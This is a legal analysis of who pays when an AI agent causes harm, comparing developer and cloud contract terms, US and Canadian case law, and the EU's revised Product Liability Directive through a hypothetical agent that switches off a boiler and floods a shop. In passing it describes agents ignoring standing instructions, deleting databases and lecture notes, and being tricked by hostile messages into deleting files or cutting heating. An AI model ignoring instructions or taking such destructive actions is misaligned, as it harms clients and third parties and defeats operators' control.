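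Agents generally use outside tools, so on the literal reading, OpenAI's output indemnity would cover almost nothing an agent does. An arbitrator might well reject that reading for this reason, but the integrator would prefer not to depend on that. An integrator with enough bargaining power could solve the problem with a short amendment limiting the exclusion to claims caused by the combination with outside tools.

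Both developers also refuse cover where the customer knew, or should have known, that the output infringed someone's rights. If an agent publishes an advertisement overnight without anyone reviewing the picture, the photographer's lawyers will argue that someone should have checked it. OpenAI also refuses cover to customers that disabled or ignored its filters and safety features, so an integrator should be able to show from its logs that they were on.

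### What the integrator owes the developer

The customer also indemnifies OpenAI. Under the May 2025 text, the customer must defend OpenAI, and pay what OpenAI owes, when a third party brings a claim related to "Customer Applications". OpenAI's older contract, *Business Terms*, defined that phrase as the customer's products that have OpenAI's services built into them. The property manager's agent fits that definition.

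Suppose the shopkeeper sues OpenAI because it has more money than a small software company. Because the claim is plainly related to the agent, the integrator has to defend OpenAI and pay whatever the shopkeeper wins. If the lawyers cost $80,000 and the shopkeeper wins $300,000, the integrator owes $380,000, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. If the integrator brought a claim against OpenAI over the same flood, it could recover at most $20,000.

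The clause makes no exception for harm that the model caused. Many American courts want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's carelessness. The integrator could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover the developer's own carelessness, although "related to" is about as broad as such wording gets.

OpenAI may have widened the indemnity in another way in 2025. The older terms required the customer to cover claims related to its inputs. The May 2025 text refers instead to "Customer Content", which the older terms defined as both inputs and outputs. If that definition carried over, the customer also indemnifies OpenAI for claims about the model's outputs, except the infringement claims that OpenAI covers itself.

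The January 2026 text now binds customers, and the customer's indemnity is the first clause to check in it. Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI still uses such a clause. OpenAI's edition for US federal buyers, approved on April 30, 2026, keeps the warranty and the twelve-month cap but replaces the customer's indemnity with the word "Reserved." Lawyers usually do that when they strike a clause from a template and want to keep the numbering. The deletion is weak evidence of what a private buyer could negotiate, because federal law generally stops agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

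Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity. The customer indemnifies it for claims related to inputs and other data the customer provides, or to prohibited uses of the service. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. An ordinary flood involves no prohibited use, so the integrator would seem not to owe Anthropic an indemnity.

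But nearly everything an agent works on reaches the model as an input, including standing instructions, tenants' messages and thermostat readings. If a wrong temperature reading led the model to turn off the heating, Anthropic could argue that the shopkeeper's claim is "related to" an input. Its argument would be weaker if the inputs were correct and the model ignored them. So under Anthropic's terms, who defends the developer can still depend on what caused the accident.

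### The cloud providers

An integrator that gets a model through a cloud provider usually contracts with that provider. The three largest cloud providers have all extended their indemnities to generative AI, as the table shows.

| Provider | Text and date | What the provider indemnifies | Other terms that bear on agents | Does the indemnity cover the flood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | List of indemnified services, undated; use restrictions, October 2026 | Intellectual property claims over output from listed services | Bars the use of AI agents for high-risk activities | No |
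| Microsoft | Customer Copyright Commitment, November 2023 | Infringement claims over output from covered products | Requires the customer to keep set safeguards in place | No |
| Amazon | Service Terms, August and October 2026; Customer Agreement, undated | Intellectual property claims over output from listed services | Makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account | No |

ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026) records that on August 20, 2026 Amazon added AWS DevOps Agent, AWS Security Agent and Amazon Quick to its "Indemnified Generative AI Services". The indemnity concerns infringing output. It could help if the DevOps agent wrote code that copied someone else's, but not if the agent deleted the customer's database. Amazon's list is the easiest to misread, because a buyer could reasonably think it means that Amazon stands behind what these agents do. The October 13,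 2026 text, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), also excludes claims that arise because the customer's own inputs infringed somebody's rights.

AWS's general customer agreement governs harm from an agent's actions. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not it authorised that activity, except to the extent that a breach by AWS caused it. This wording predates AI agents, but it still applies if a hostile message tricks an agent into deleting files, because the deletion is activity under the customer's account.

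Google Cloud's list of indemnified services covers Gemini Enterprise, a product for running agents, and generally available versions of its Gemini models, but not previews. Google changed its restrictions on use in October 2026 to name "AI Agents", according to ConductAtlas. Customers may not use them for high-risk activities, which in Google's contracts broadly means uses whose failure could kill people or cause severe damage. Heating flats probably doesn't qualify, though controlling the heating in a hospital might. The change doesn't increase what Google would pay, but it gives Google another breach of contract to cite after a serious accident.

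Microsoft made its commitment in 2023, when most customers were buying chatbots and writing assistants. It agreed to defend business customers against infringement claims over output and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they used the filters and other safeguards it had built in. An integrator should check the product terms in force on the day it signs, because the required safeguards may have changed.

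None of the three indemnities covers the loss when an agent sends money to the wrong account, wipes a database or freezes a pipe. The customer's claim then depends on the contract's warranties, exclusions and liability caps.

### Models without a paid supplier

An integrator that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines usually has no paid supplier to claim against. It has a licence, and the common licences contain few promises.

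Under the Apache License 2.0, a 2004 software licence that many developers now use for models, contributors provide the work "as is" and are not liable for damages unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. They do not promise to defend users against copyright claims. The shorter MIT licence has much the same terms. Neither licence needs a cap based on twelve months of fees, because the model is free.

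OpenAI offers models both through a paid service and under an open licence. A customer of the paid service gets a warranty tied to the documentation and an uncapped indemnity for infringement. A firm that downloaded gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache licence, gets neither. This makes little difference for the flood, because the paid customer would probably recover nothing either. But without the indemnity, the firm could have to pay the whole cost of a lawsuit like the photographer's.

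The Apache licence also lets integrators offer their own clients a warranty or an indemnity, but only on their own responsibility, and they must protect the model's contributors from any resulting liability. If the integrator guarantees the property manager that no pipe will freeze, and somebody sues the model's developer because of that guarantee, the integrator pays.

Some developers also require users to cover claims made against the developer. Under the April 2024 licence for Llama 3, the user indemnifies Meta against third-party claims related to the user's use or distribution of the model. An integrator can therefore owe the developer a legal defence even if the model was free and came with no warranty.

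Paying a company to host an open model gives only partial protection, because the host mainly sells computing. Google Cloud's list of indemnified models, for instance, includes only Google's own, so another developer's open model running on the same platform is not covered unless a different term includes it.

In exchange, the integrator can keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes, retrain it, and repeat an investigator's tests years later. The developer of a downloaded model cannot see how anyone uses it, cannot switch it off and earns no fees from it. These are good reasons for leaving the loss with the integrator, and they are much stronger here than for a paid service.

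### Why the terms look like this, and whether they should

Developers assign risk to their customers mainly because customers control how the model is used. Accordingly, OpenAI's section 14 begins with the customer's decisions about access, authority and instructions. A developer that answers millions of requests doesn't know that one of them is connected to a boiler in an empty flat in January, but the integrator does and can add a frost-protection rule in an afternoon.

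The fees are also small beside the possible losses. If the developer keeps $6,000 of the $20,000 that the integrator pays each year, one flood that causes $300,000 in damage would use up a year's profit from fifty such customers. If developers had to cover losses of that size, they would charge more, even to integrators whose agents only sort emails, or refuse risky uses. Thousands of agents also run on the same model, so a single fault might cause losses at many firms in the same week. Anthropic has the customer agree that the limits on liability are "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that the price assumes them.

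Only the developer can change the model. An integrator can write clearer instructions and block dangerous commands, but if the model tends to ignore instructions, every integrator has to guard against that separately, while the developer could reduce the problem once for all of them. Integrators also can't take the model apart to find the fault, because both developers prohibit reverse engineering.

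A developer can also change the model while the integrator is relying on it. Under the May 2025 text, OpenAI has to notify customers of an update only if it materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with thirty days' notice. An update that made the model slightly more likely to switch off boilers would not reduce what the service can do, so OpenAI would not have to announce it under that clause, but the integrator would still be responsible for the new behaviour.

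## Claims outside the contract in the United States and Canada

The shopkeeper never agreed to the developer's terms, so the caps and exclusions in them do not limit the shopkeeper's claim. Without a contract, though, the shopkeeper needs another legal basis for suing, and that is harder to find against defendants further up the supply chain. The property manager, who put the agent to work, is closest to the shopkeeper in that chain, and the developer is furthest away.

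### Can a firm blame its agent?

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page explaining that policy.

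The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What the chatbot said was untrue or misleading.
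- Air Canada was careless in letting it say so.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five elements and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is a limited precedent because it binds no other court and Air Canada defended itself poorly, offering no evidence about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms that it didn't produce. Rivers found the airline careless without discussing how a careful firm would test a chatbot, so a firm with good testing records might do better. Still, a property manager would probably be responsible for what its agent does to the heating, just as Air Canada was for what its chatbot told a customer.

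California has since barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer, the integrator and the property manager. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. For example, the integrator can argue that the developer sold a model that ignores clear instructions, but not that the agent decided on its own to turn off the boiler.

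Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove the other parts of a claim to hold anyone liable. The law may also be hard to apply when a defendant says that no one could have predicted the agent's strange series of steps. The law permits this argument about foreseeability, but it sounds much like the one the law forbids. This difficulty matters little for the flood, because a burst pipe was foreseeable.

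### A supplier as its clients' agent

In law, "agent" has long meant a person or firm that acts on another's behalf. A software supplier can be its clients' agent in this sense, and Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday on that basis. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring system. According to ASE, an employers' association, he says the system rejected him every time, sometimes at one or two in the morning. The employers were Workday's clients, but Mobley had no contract to supply Workday or buy from it.

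Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that in July 2024 the federal court in Northern California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, but the court saw a single policy of using the system to score and screen people.

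The case was still pending in late April 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). These rulings let Mobley's claims proceed but do not establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

An integrator that screens applicants for a hundred employers can face one very large case, whereas employers that each screened their own applicants would face a hundred separate disputes. But the theory depends on employment statutes that cover employers' agents as well as employers, so it would not help the shopkeeper. It would also be hard to apply to a model developer. The employers handed the screening to Workday, but a developer that sells model access to a firm like Workday has no dealings with the employers and may not know that its model is reading job applications.

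### Negligence and the duty of care

The shopkeeper's claim against the developer would probably start with negligence. The most useful American ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to simulated characters on the app Character A.I. and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the court let all but one of the claims it examined go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

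The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. The court agreed that a firm does not normally have to prevent someone's suicide unless it has taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. But it relied on a broader Florida rule, under which a defendant has a duty whenever its activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others that it can control. The court found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged the defendants knew the dangers before they released the app.

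That reasoning applies readily to the integrator. Anyone who connects a language model to boilers creates a foreseeable risk of frozen pipes and can control it with a frost rule. The reasoning applies less readily to a developer that only sells access to its model, because Character Technologies had built both the model and the app. Such a developer can foresee that some customer will connect the model to heating, but it does not choose the boilers or set the limits. It can control how reliably the model follows instructions, and the shopkeeper would have to argue that this is enough control.

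Canadian courts apply a slightly different test, asking whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough, which lawyers call proximity. Proximity is seldom a serious obstacle when a careless manufacturer's goods injure someone or damage their property. It is unsettled whether a model supplier is in the same position as a manufacturer of goods.

Even if the developer owes a duty, the shopkeeper must prove that the developer was careless. Showing that the model ignored an instruction in 30 of 200 runs does not prove carelessness by itself. Internal tests showing that the developer knew about the fault and could have reduced it cheaply would be better evidence. The shopkeeper can demand those records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in an American lawsuit, but this would be expensive for a small business.

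### Is a model a product?

Strict product liability would not require the shopkeeper to prove carelessness, but it applies only to products. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing for Law.com, say the prevailing theory is that software is not a product. Character Technologies relied on this theory and said its app was a service.

The Florida court's answer depended on what had caused the harm. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products, so a parent cannot bring a product claim over the story in a violent video game. They distinguish this content from the physical object that carries it. In 2022, a Florida trial court had extended this distinction to software in a case brought by a person struck by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft. The victim said that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and the court held that the app was a product because the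 complaint concerned how it worked, not any idea expressed in it. In *Garcia*, the court likewise held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms.

The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the harm usually comes from what it says. It should be easier to apply to an agent. If an agent sends a thermostat the command "off", the harm comes from the boiler stopping, not from anyone reading the command or being persuaded by it. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. The court was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The argument should be weaker still for an agent, because a command to a thermostat looks even less like speech.

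It is less clear that the developer's part of an agent is a product. The integrator sells finished software, much as Character Technologies did. The developer keeps its model on its own computers and answers requests, which looks more like a service, unless it releases the weights for others to download. A firm that gives its model away could then be more exposed to liability than one that charges for it, which would be odd. No ruling in these cases settles the question.

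Other courts have disagreed about whether software generally is a product. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held that social media platforms were not products, but allowed a negligence claim to proceed. A month later, a federal court in California decided that particular functions of such platforms could support product claims. Kuhl's ruling is mildly encouraging for the shopkeeper, because a case can continue even if the argument about products fails.

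*Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the reasoning. Commentators have often read more into the ruling than the court decided, though they may turn out to be right. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls it "a complete game-changer", and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes courts as extending a design-based analysis from social media to AI.

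The next important ruling will probably come from San Francisco. In February 2026 the Superior Court there combined twelve suits over psychological harm and deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 the group had 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that its design choices are product defects. In April a judge declined to pause a separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling did not address who is liable.

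State governments are also suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that attorneys general filed on October 14, mainly over allegedly unfounded safety claims. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, but it does not ask the court to decide how a developer and an integrator should share a third party's loss.

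### What makes a product defective

If the shopkeeper persuades a court that the agent or the model is a product, they must then show that it is defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect, and some fit AI better than others.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Software rarely has one, because every copy is the same. If the model ignores the eight-degree instruction in 30 runs out of 200, every copy of the model behaves that way. The shopkeeper could reply that the developer designed the model to follow instructions, so each failure departs from the design. A court would probably resist this argument, since it would turn every mistake by any model into a manufacturing defect. A better example of a manufacturing defect would be a faulty server that garbled the model's answers for only a few customers.

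A design defect affects the whole product line. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* sets out the two usual tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The first test is poorly suited to an AI agent in someone else's building, because the shopkeeper had no expectations of it. The second is more promising, though in many states the claimant has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm.

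A claimant can easily identify an alternative design for the integrator's agent, namely the same agent with a rule that stops it switching off boilers in a frost. The developer's alternative would be a differently trained model, and an expert would have to show that such a model was feasible and no worse at other things. The best evidence might be a competitor's model. If that model cost the same and ignored the instruction in only 2 of 200 runs, the developer would struggle to argue that no better design was possible. California law is more favorable to claimants, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks. This helps claimants considerably when only the defendant knows how it trained the model.

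The last kind is an inadequate warning. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, which was enough at that stage. The claim fails if a warning would have changed nothing, for example because the claimant already knew the risk. A shopkeeper would never have seen a warning about the model, so they would have to argue that a warning to the integrator or the property manager would have prevented the flood.

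### The developer as a component supplier

The developer's strongest defence may be that it sold only a part. American courts have long been reluctant to blame the maker of a sound component for a badly designed finished product. A firm that sells a good valve does not have to study every machine that someone might build around it. Under the rule that the Florida court applied in *Garcia*, a component maker is liable in either of two situations:

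- The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The component maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Google raised this point as a defendant. The founders of Character Technologies had worked on Google's language model LaMDA, and Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model underneath the app. She also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. The Florida court held that these allegations were enough to treat Google as a component maker that had substantially participated in the integration. Google strongly disagreed, and a spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*,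 that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

The court also set limits that may matter more to developers than the result. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. Publishing research is therefore safe under this rule. The court also distinguished an older case in which a company had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn. The joint design did not count as substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

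A developer of a general-purpose model can make a good argument from the car seats. It sells everyone the same model through the same interface, and the integrator chooses the tools, instructions and approvals. The developer trained the model to use tools, but not to operate this heating system. If the developer had to pay for every bad integration, it would in effect be insuring thousands of products it never saw.

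The shopkeeper has two replies. The first is that the developer may have done much more than sell a part. Some developers help large customers build their agents, and any developer can change a hosted model after the integrator has finished testing it. The defence would be badly damaged if one of the developer's engineers had helped write the heating instructions. The second reply is that the model itself was defective, in which case it doesn't matter whether the developer took part in the integration. On this argument, if a firm markets a model for running agents, a tendency to ignore clear instructions is a defect in the model, like a valve that sticks open in 15% of cases.

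The second reply seems better for an ordinary customer of a paid service, who gets no help from the developer's engineers. But it brings back the problem of proving a design defect, because a court has to decide how reliably a general-purpose model should follow instructions. Unlike valves, which have standards, models have no agreed failure rate, and the same model may be good enough to sort emails but unfit to control a boiler without supervision.

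Close involvement can also expose a developer to a claim of aiding and abetting. In *Garcia*, the court let the plaintiff argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and routine services do not count as substantial help. The court contrasted Google's alleged support, which was tailored to one customer's needs, with the services Twitter offered to everyone, which the Supreme Court considered in a 2023 case. A developer that treats all its customers alike is safer under both doctrines, but it may then give less help to an integrator that is about to make a dangerous mistake.

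### Warning the integrator

The developer has no practical way to warn the shopkeeper or the thousands of other people whose premises an agent might flood. In such cases, a supplier can often meet its legal duty by warning a knowledgeable intermediary, a buyer that understands the danger and can pass the warning on or guard against it.

The California Supreme Court set out the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric*, a 2016 asbestos case. The supplier must either warn its immediate buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on that buyer to protect people further down the supply chain. Special Electric lost because it had not shown that it relied on its buyer in this way.

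A model developer's protection under the rule depends largely on how specifically the integrator must know the danger. Every integrator knows that language models make mistakes, and developers state this in their terms. An integrator might still not know that a particular model tends to turn off whatever device is producing error messages. If the developer knew that and mentioned only that outputs may be inaccurate, it has a weak claim to the rule's protection. If it published the test results, the integrator would have little excuse for ignoring them, and the shopkeeper's claim would shift towards the integrator.

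A developer's reliance on its customers must also be reasonable, which is easier to show for a bank with its own engineers than for a two-person company that signed up with a credit card. Since developers sell to both on the same terms, a court might find identical warnings adequate in one case and inadequate in the other. The rule also applies only to warnings and does not excuse a defective design, however well the developer described it.

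### When only money is lost

The shopkeeper has a large advantage because the water ruined physical stock. A client that has lost only money, such as the property manager whose agent paid the same plumber ten times, faces the economic loss rule, which usually limits such claims to contract law. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to defective products in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* in 1986. Turbines on several ships had damaged only themselves, and the Court held that the ships' operators had to rely on contract and warranty law.

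Applied to agents, this rule usually limits the property manager to its contract with the integrator, and the integrator to the developer's terms, which contain the cap and the exclusions. A business that had no contract with anyone is no better off. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for their lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue, since the leak had also hurt those businesses' suppliers and the suppliers' suppliers.

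Canada's closest case resembles the AI supply chain even more. Maple Leaf Foods recalled meat in 2008 because of a bacterial outbreak, and franchisees of the sandwich chain Mr. Sub lost sales. Their contracts with the franchisor required them to use Maple Leaf's meat, but they had no contract with Maple Leaf itself. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim by five votes to four. The majority thought that businesses in a chain of contracts should protect themselves through those contracts. Like most small firms that buy agents, the franchisees had little power to negotiate theirs. The narrow vote suggests that the point is still arguable.

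Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but Moffatt won because Air Canada had made a careless statement directly to its own customer, who relied on it. Many American courts also allow claims for negligent misrepresentation, though usually on narrower conditions. A client might bring such a claim against a developer that publicly described its model as safe for unattended payments. The claim would be weak if the developer had said only that its model was good at using tools.

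Deleted data is the difficult case. If an agent wipes a client's database, the loss can be described as property damage, which can support a tort claim, or as purely financial, which generally can't. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether data is property that can be physically damaged. Even a court that treated data as property might not help the car-rental firms in the PocketOS case, because they didn't own the database.

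### Dividing the damages

Suppose the shopkeeper sues all three firms over the $300,000 and wins. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the integrator for omitting the frost rule, 30% to the developer for a model that did not follow its instructions, and 20% to the property manager for never checking the empty flats. If the shopkeeper had also been careless, for example by ignoring a dripping ceiling for a week, most states would reduce the award.

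If every defendant can pay, each bears its percentage of fault. But a small integrator might well be bankrupt, and states differ on who then covers its share. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, and the victim bears what the bankrupt firm can't pay. Florida generally follows this rule. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant, which then has to recover what it can from the others. California keeps this rule for economic damages, which include repairs and ruined stock, but not for pain and suffering. When one defendant is insolvent, California courts have divided the missing share between the solvent ones in proportion to their fault.

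| Who bears the $300,000 if the integrator is bankrupt | Share of fault | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Developer | 30% | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Property manager | 20% | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Shopkeeper | 0% | $150,000 | $0 |

Strict product liability can make a firm liable for more than negligence would. California appeal courts have held that when a defective product injures someone, firms in the same chain of supply are jointly liable for all of that person's damages, including pain and suffering. An injured tenant might therefore have reason to argue that the developer supplied part of a product, even where a negligence claim would also succeed. Ontario, like several other Canadian provinces, lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers.

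If the integrator is solvent and has promised in their contract to indemnify the developer for claims about its application, as OpenAI's May 2025 terms require, the developer can then try to recover its $90,000 from the integrator. If it succeeds, the integrator would pay 80% of the damages and some of the developer's legal costs, even though the jury found the developer 30% at fault. The indemnity is worth almost nothing once the integrator is bankrupt, so a developer's liability to outsiders costs it most when its customers are small and uninsured.

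## Claims outside the contract in the European Union

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), which lawyers call the revised Product Liability Directive, imposes strict liability and expressly covers software. American courts are still arguing about whether product liability law covers software. If the flood happened in the European Union, the directive would not help the shopkeeper recover the value of the ruined stock, but it could help a tenant in the flat below the burst pipe a great deal.

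### When the new rules start

The directive replaces one from 1985. It applies to products that a firm first puts on the EU market, or into use, after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, the tenant generally can't enforce the directive against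 a private firm. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that law may not mention software.

The start date is also harder to apply to software than to physical goods. An agent that went on sale in October 2026 falls under the old rules, and lawyers disputed whether those covered software. But the new rules treat software that is substantially changed by an update as a new product, dated to the day of the change. If the integrator leaves its October agent alone and the developer replaces the model behind it in January, the model may fall under the new rules and the agent under the old ones. It is unclear how a court would handle that.

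### Whose losses count

Only a natural person, not a company, can claim. Suppose the tenant, a translator who works from home, slips on the wet floor and breaks a wrist, and the water ruins the furniture and a laptop.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's broken wrist, including lost income | Yes | It is an injury to a person |
| The tenant's furniture | Yes | It is private property |
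| A laptop used both for work and at home | Yes | The exclusion covers only property used solely for work |
| Family photos on the laptop | Yes, unless the tenant can restore them for free | They are private data |
| Translations for customers on the laptop | No | They are data used for work |
| The shopkeeper's stock | No | It is property used solely for work |
| The property manager's ten payments to one plumber | No | They are a pure economic loss |

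An insurer that has compensated the tenant can take over the tenant's claim under the directive, but the shopkeeper's insurer can't, because the shopkeeper has no such claim.

These limits exclude most of what goes wrong with office agents. PocketOS's booking records were business data, and so, almost certainly, were the law professor's lecture notes that Claude deleted. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money, citing JPMorgan, which leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The contract, with its caps and exclusions, therefore decides most of what a business client in Hamburg can recover, much as it does for one in Ohio.

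### Is a model on someone else's server a product?

For the tenant, the answer is probably yes. The directive's preamble treats software as a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, and the integrator is plainly such a provider.

EU law distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and the only AI firms the preamble names as manufacturers are providers of systems. But the preamble also treats software developers as manufacturers, and a firm that trains a model and runs it for customers is a software developer in any ordinary sense.

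A developer could make two arguments against this. The first is that the directive does not cover information, such as the text of an e-book or mere source code, and a model is in one sense just a file of numbers. That argument seems weak for a hosted model, because the developer runs the file, and running it turns off the boiler. The second is that answering requests is a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. But the directive counts a digital service as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it and the product's maker controls the connection. The preamble's examples include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. An agent can't perform any of its functions without its model.

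The directive makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable, and it defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. If a court decided that the developer supplied only a service, the developer could argue that it manufactured nothing. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of counting services as components, so the argument will probably fail, but no court has had the chance to rule on it.

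The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an integrator builds such software into its agent, the integrator alone is liable for the defects. It is unclear whether a company acts outside a commercial activity when it offers one model's weights as a free download but sells access to other models. Januschewsky, who builds software for sale, suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a price. The directive's text supports that view, since it treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business.

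### Either firm can owe the whole sum

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Warnings don't cure a defect, so a line in the terms about inaccurate outputs gives the developer little protection against the tenant. The existence of a better product also doesn't by itself prove a defect, so evidence that a competitor's model ignored the eight-degree instruction in only 2 of 200 runs would help the tenant less than it might in an American court.

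The public can surely expect a heating system not to let the pipes freeze, so the tenant has a good case that the agent was defective. The case that the model was defective is less certain, because in Europe too there is no agreement on what failure rate is acceptable for a general-purpose model. Foreseeable use is also taken into account, which weakens the position of a developer that markets its model for running agents. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report on the German act, Nicolas (2026) expects that the courts will have to work out when a software fault justifies compensation.

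The integrator is liable for its agent's defects even when they come from the model, because it chose to build the model into the agent. The developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The tenant can then collect the full loss from either firm. If the tenant loses €60,000 and the integrator is bankrupt, the developer owes the full amount, even if the integrator was mostly to blame. In the United States, whether the developer would owe the full amount depends on the state.

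An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the compensation owed. If a hostile message tricked the agent into turning off the heating, and the agent was defective because it was so easy to trick, both firms may still be liable for the tenant's full loss. They may owe less if the tenant's own carelessness contributed to the harm.

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. The AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. The directive's definition seems wide enough to include that representative. If so, a firm hired to deal with regulators would be liable for damage the model causes, such as a flood.

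### Changing the agent or the model

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. An ordinary integrator is already the manufacturer because it made the agent, so this rule matters more for the property manager. A client that only uses an agent is not its manufacturer, but it may become one if it removes the frost rule and connects the agent to the gas supply.

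An integrator that downloads a model and retrains it can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product it had not affected. A firm that refurbishes a washing machine with a new motor can do this by showing that the fault was in the old door. This is harder with a retrained model, because retraining can slightly change nearly all of its parameters, and no expert could easily identify a part that stayed the same.

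When a firm retrains a model through the developer's own paid service, the developer may remain liable for the retrained model, because a manufacturer keeps control of changes that it authorises. The developer could argue that it provided only the technical means. The preamble says that merely making a connection technically possible is not consent, but that sentence is about adding components, and it is unclear whether it also covers retraining.

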